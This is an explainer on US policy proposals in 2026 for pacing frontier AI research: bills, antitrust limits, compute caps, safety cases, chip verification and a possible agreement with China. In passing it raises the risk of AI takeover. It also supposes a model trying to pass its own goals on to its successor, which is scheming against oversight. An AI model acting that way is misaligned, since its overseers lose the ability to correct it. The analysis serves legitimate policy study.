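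Campaign groups have made a similar complaint about voluntary promises of openness. In a letter to the US Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation posted in September (ARI, 2026), they wrote that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding standards and independent auditors to examine models before both internal and public use.

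### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

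IFP read the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response. It thought the evidence supported rapid progress towards full automation, and noted that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to reach it by 2028. The other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments, which IFP could not rule out.

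Mowshowitz says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". OpenAI therefore supports pacing in principle. But endorsing the letter did not commit either company to a slower schedule, because the tools would not constrain a lab until somebody used them.

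In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every company, joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and coordination with China on safety while export controls stayed in place.

### Why labs cannot easily agree among themselves

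If no lab can slow down alone, the labs could try to agree on a common pace, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to produce less or to postpone better products could count as such an agreement. Competitors may legally all slow down if each decides to do so independently.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

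Public statements of a shared opinion are weak evidence of an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough to sustain an antitrust conspiracy claim. A lab that publicly promises to slow down if its rivals do takes a greater legal risk, because the promise looks more like an offer. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their damages, so company lawyers may discourage even talks that a court would probably allow.

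Good intentions are also a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous construction. The court rejected the argument and said that anyone who thought competition was harmful in a particular industry should take the matter to Congress.

An antitrust waiver would remove the legal risk from the talks it covered. A narrow waiver might let labs exchange test results and incident reports without letting them set release dates together, which would protect customers but would not slow any lab down. A broad waiver would let a few companies decide in private how fast their whole industry moves, and any of them could still break the agreement.

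A law avoids most of these problems. Companies that slow down because a statute requires it have not conspired, and a long-standing doctrine lets competitors lobby together for such a statute without breaking antitrust law. The antitrust objection is therefore weak against legislation, though it is serious against a private pact between labs.

### What the bills could do to a lab's own research

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws. They differ greatly in how much they would regulate what happens inside a lab.

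Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four others, and it went to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text on Trahan's website, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. According to her office's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. The largest would also have to hire a government-licensed private verifier to keep assessing whether their precautions were adequate.

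These are mostly oversight measures. The July version also sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation for each day it continues, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation in total. Still, a year-long violation would draw a fine of at most $365 million, or about 2% of what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its rate in the first half of 2026. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

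Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like other rules that apply at release, the bill would let research inside the lab continue before approval.

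The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in regulating a lab's internal work. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release, and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

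The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, require "meaningful human oversight" of frontier development and require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to it. These powers cover most of the internal limits that researchers have proposed. A bound on inputs could be a cap on research compute, and an oversight requirement could make people review the changes that AI agents write. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

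However, a power to set limits slows nobody until CAISI uses it, and the company itself would specify the bounds. A company that planned to triple its research compute could specify a fourfold bound and comply without changing its plans, unless CAISI rejected the figure. CAISI would also do better to bound inputs than capabilities, because an inspector can count the chips before a training run starts, while capabilities can only be measured afterwards, and imprecisely.

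Amodei outlined legislation on 30 November but did not offer a bill. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement (his proposed waiting period), and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block internal training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would leave states free to go further in most areas and would not let compliance protect companies from lawsuits.

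That is much stronger than what Anthropic had been proposing to lawmakers. In mid-October, Politico published a leaked draft of the company's bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft's threshold for blocking a model is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. A threshold based on direct harm is also a poor fit for automated research, because a model that doubled the pace of AI development might not threaten 50 people itself, even if its successors did.

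| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Possible effect on a lab's own research | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Outline in an essay | A waiting period, and blocks on internal training or use | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act | July version in committee, revised version from Trahan | Mainly reports and outside assessment, with a power to block dangerous models | Licensed private verifiers |
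| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Mainly indirect, since approval applies to release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal use, bounds on inputs or growth in capabilities, and required human oversight | Government evaluators inside companies |

None of these proposals is law. When the present Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill but that the White House may be unreceptive. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the SAFE draft, the only bipartisan proposal of the three, has one Republican backer.

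Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. If it became law in March 2027, its main limits would start in September 2028. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a lab would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in nearly three years at the earlier rate. Emergency orders to halt a dangerous model would be available almost at once, but they suit a crisis, and gradual acceleration may never produce an obvious one. Amodei (2026) had made the general point in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI can go from a toy to something transformative in the years Congress takes to act.

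The AI Futures Project believes the government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, although preparing would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The June order restricting two Anthropic models, for example, was quick but badly aimed.

### What should trigger a slowdown

A compute cap can restrain labs from the day it takes effect, whether or not their models are dangerous yet. Many people would rather slow a lab only when there is a specific reason to.

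In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei favours "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. A lab would have to present a safety case, and if the case failed, it could not train or use the model until it had fixed the problem.

In August the AI Futures Project described the advantages of this approach. If a lab caught its model trying to pass its own goals on to the next one, a compute cap would leave that model running on fewer chips, whereas a safety-case rule could take it out of service. Such a rule would also give labs a reason to choose safer designs, even ones that need ten times as much computing, because doing so would get them permission to proceed. Under a cap, a lab that chose such a design would fall behind.

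The group then turned the idea into a numerical limit on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's probability of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates for each company and require the company to keep its average below a set level.

To illustrate what that level might be, the group used its example of a 1.5-year advance from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. It assumed a 75% chance that AI would irreversibly take over during such a rapid advance, and supposed that regulation could reduce this to about 40% with the United States still ahead of China. For three frontier companies, that came to an average of roughly 1% a month. The size of the figure is easy to check. If each company runs an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total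 is:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But a monthly ceiling still lets total risk grow over time. If regulation stretched the same advance over three years, three companies at the ceiling would run a combined risk of about 66%. The ceiling would therefore have to fall as the slowdown got longer, or a slower schedule could allow more total risk than a faster one.

The group itself calls a 1% risk enormously high. American aviation rules cap the chance of catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight hour, and here the failure would be the permanent loss of human control and possibly extinction. The group still thought labs might find even 1% extremely difficult to achieve, because they would need plans for events such as a training run producing a far more capable model than expected.

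The estimates would also depend heavily on who made them. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%, the average is about 1.6%, and the company has to slow down. If the government replaces the most worried assessor with one who agrees with the first, the average falls to 0.3%. A compute cap leaves less room for such favours, because it applies the same percentage to every company.

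In August the AI Futures Project considered a well-run risk ceiling the ideal system. It now prefers compute caps, and recently published a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland says the difficulty is that the science is not yet good enough to assess these risks without contested judgement calls. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is a small example of such a dispute. The group still wants the government to be able to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

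IFP's plan would leave research alone until it accelerated past a threshold, then give companies incentives to move staff and chips to safer uses. IFP hopes a concrete threshold would let people with different forecasts compromise, since someone who doubts research will ever accelerate that much should expect the rule never to apply.

This is an advantage only if the government can measure the threshold in time. Anthropic's experience with its own threshold is discouraging, since the company warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. A lab in a close race might also refuse a subsidy offered for slowing down. If the activities IFP has in mind resemble the ones Anthropic's threshold covers, IFP's threshold may already have been crossed by November, three months after IFP published the plan and before anyone had set up a way to respond.

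Forethought, a research non-profit, had earlier proposed that companies adopt a speed limit on their own progress, with an exception for a company whose rivals are less cautious. The exception is reasonable for a voluntary rule, but it is also the most likely way for the limit to fail, because most labs consider themselves more careful than their competitors and could claim the exception.

The government could use caps and safety cases together. It could impose a moderate cap from the start, since a cap requires no agreement on how dangerous a model is, and it could also have the power to block particular models that pose dangers the cap misses. It could rely more on safety cases as assessors got better at judging them.

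### Checking that a lab complies

Under the SAFE draft, the government would employ the evaluators who work inside companies. The other two bills rely on independent organisations. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and hire its verifier, much as public companies hire their financial auditors. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, and the main check on this is the government's power to withdraw the verifier's licence. Labs will soon have some practice with outside auditors in any case. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

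Inspection might be fairly simple. The AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and strong whistleblower protections could be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties for lying are harsh. Many employees would have to cooperate to divert thousands of chips to forbidden experiments, and the July letter suggests that quite a few of them would report it.

Auditors inside a company can ask what its chips are doing, but they may not know about chips that the company keeps elsewhere. To find those chips, a government needs to track chips from the factory onwards. A registry would record who owns each advanced chip and which data centre it is in. To test a declared location, a trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be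 more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Mowshowitz lists as Amodei's requests to Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad.

Inspectors can't tell from a chip's location whether it is answering customers or running experiments. To find out, they could require the lab to keep sealed records of its jobs, then rerun a sample on a trusted machine to see if the results match. If 1% of the jobs were disguised research and a rerun always exposed the disguise, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reruns would miss jobs that the lab left out of the records, so inspectors would also have to compare the total recorded work with the number of chips and the hours they ran.

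The hard part is doing this without exposing a lab's secrets or customers' data, particularly when the inspector works for a rival government. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry form a consortium to develop the technology. The consortium would coordinate construction of a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify, and set up hardware on which researchers could test verification methods. For countries that refuse inspections, IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor computing power. Domestic rules can start before any of this is ready, but an agreement between rival governments would need much more of it in place.

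### Would slowing American labs help China?

A US law would not bind Chinese labs, and the most common objection to any limit is that they would use the delay to take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal.

The strength of this reply depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Suppose American labs are six months ahead, both sides advance at the same speed, and a law then slows the American labs to a quarter of that speed.

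| Assumption about Chinese labs | Their pace after the US limit | How long the six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| They make all their progress independently | Unchanged | 8 months |
| Half their progress comes from copying, which slows with American models | 62.5% of the earlier pace | 16 months |
| Half their progress came from copying, and the United States stops it completely | 50% of the earlier pace | 24 months |

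The one-half share is an invented figure, and US officials and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about the real one. In this example, stopping the copying doubles the time available but doesn't preserve the lead. The effect would also be delayed, because Chinese labs could continue to distil existing models. The last row shows how much longer the United States could sustain an internal limit if it also stopped the copying.

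Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, chiefly controls on chips and the machines that make them, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

Lifland thinks this underestimates how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If it takes an extra year or two, a protected American lead might just about cover it. If it takes many years, as Lifland believes, no plausible lead is long enough and China has to slow down as well. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is, and neither can show the answer in advance.

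Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The Soviet testing pause of 1985 did not win over the United States, which gives some reason to doubt that an American pause would persuade China. But a country that has never restrained its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation, and a domestic law would at least give it something to trade.

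### A proposed agreement with China

Lifland mentions two models for such a deal. One is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own scenario, in which countries coordinate before they regulate much at home. The other is a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, written in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit.

Under that draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbade training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the July FRONTIER Act's threshold, so it would stop frontier training instead of pacing it. The parties would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

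The proposed agreement includes a research ban because a limit on training alone would weaken as algorithms improved. The ban would also be the hardest part for inspectors to enforce. A new algorithm may need only a few researchers and a modest number of experiments, and the Soviet Union hid a far bigger research programme from the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose some cheating, but neither government could be confident that the other's scientists felt free to talk. The ban would also stop some useful safety work. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

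The United States and China have started with something much smaller. Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP proposes using the existing dialogue between the two countries to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. Inspectors could then test their methods before anything important depended on them, though neither step would slow a lab in either country.
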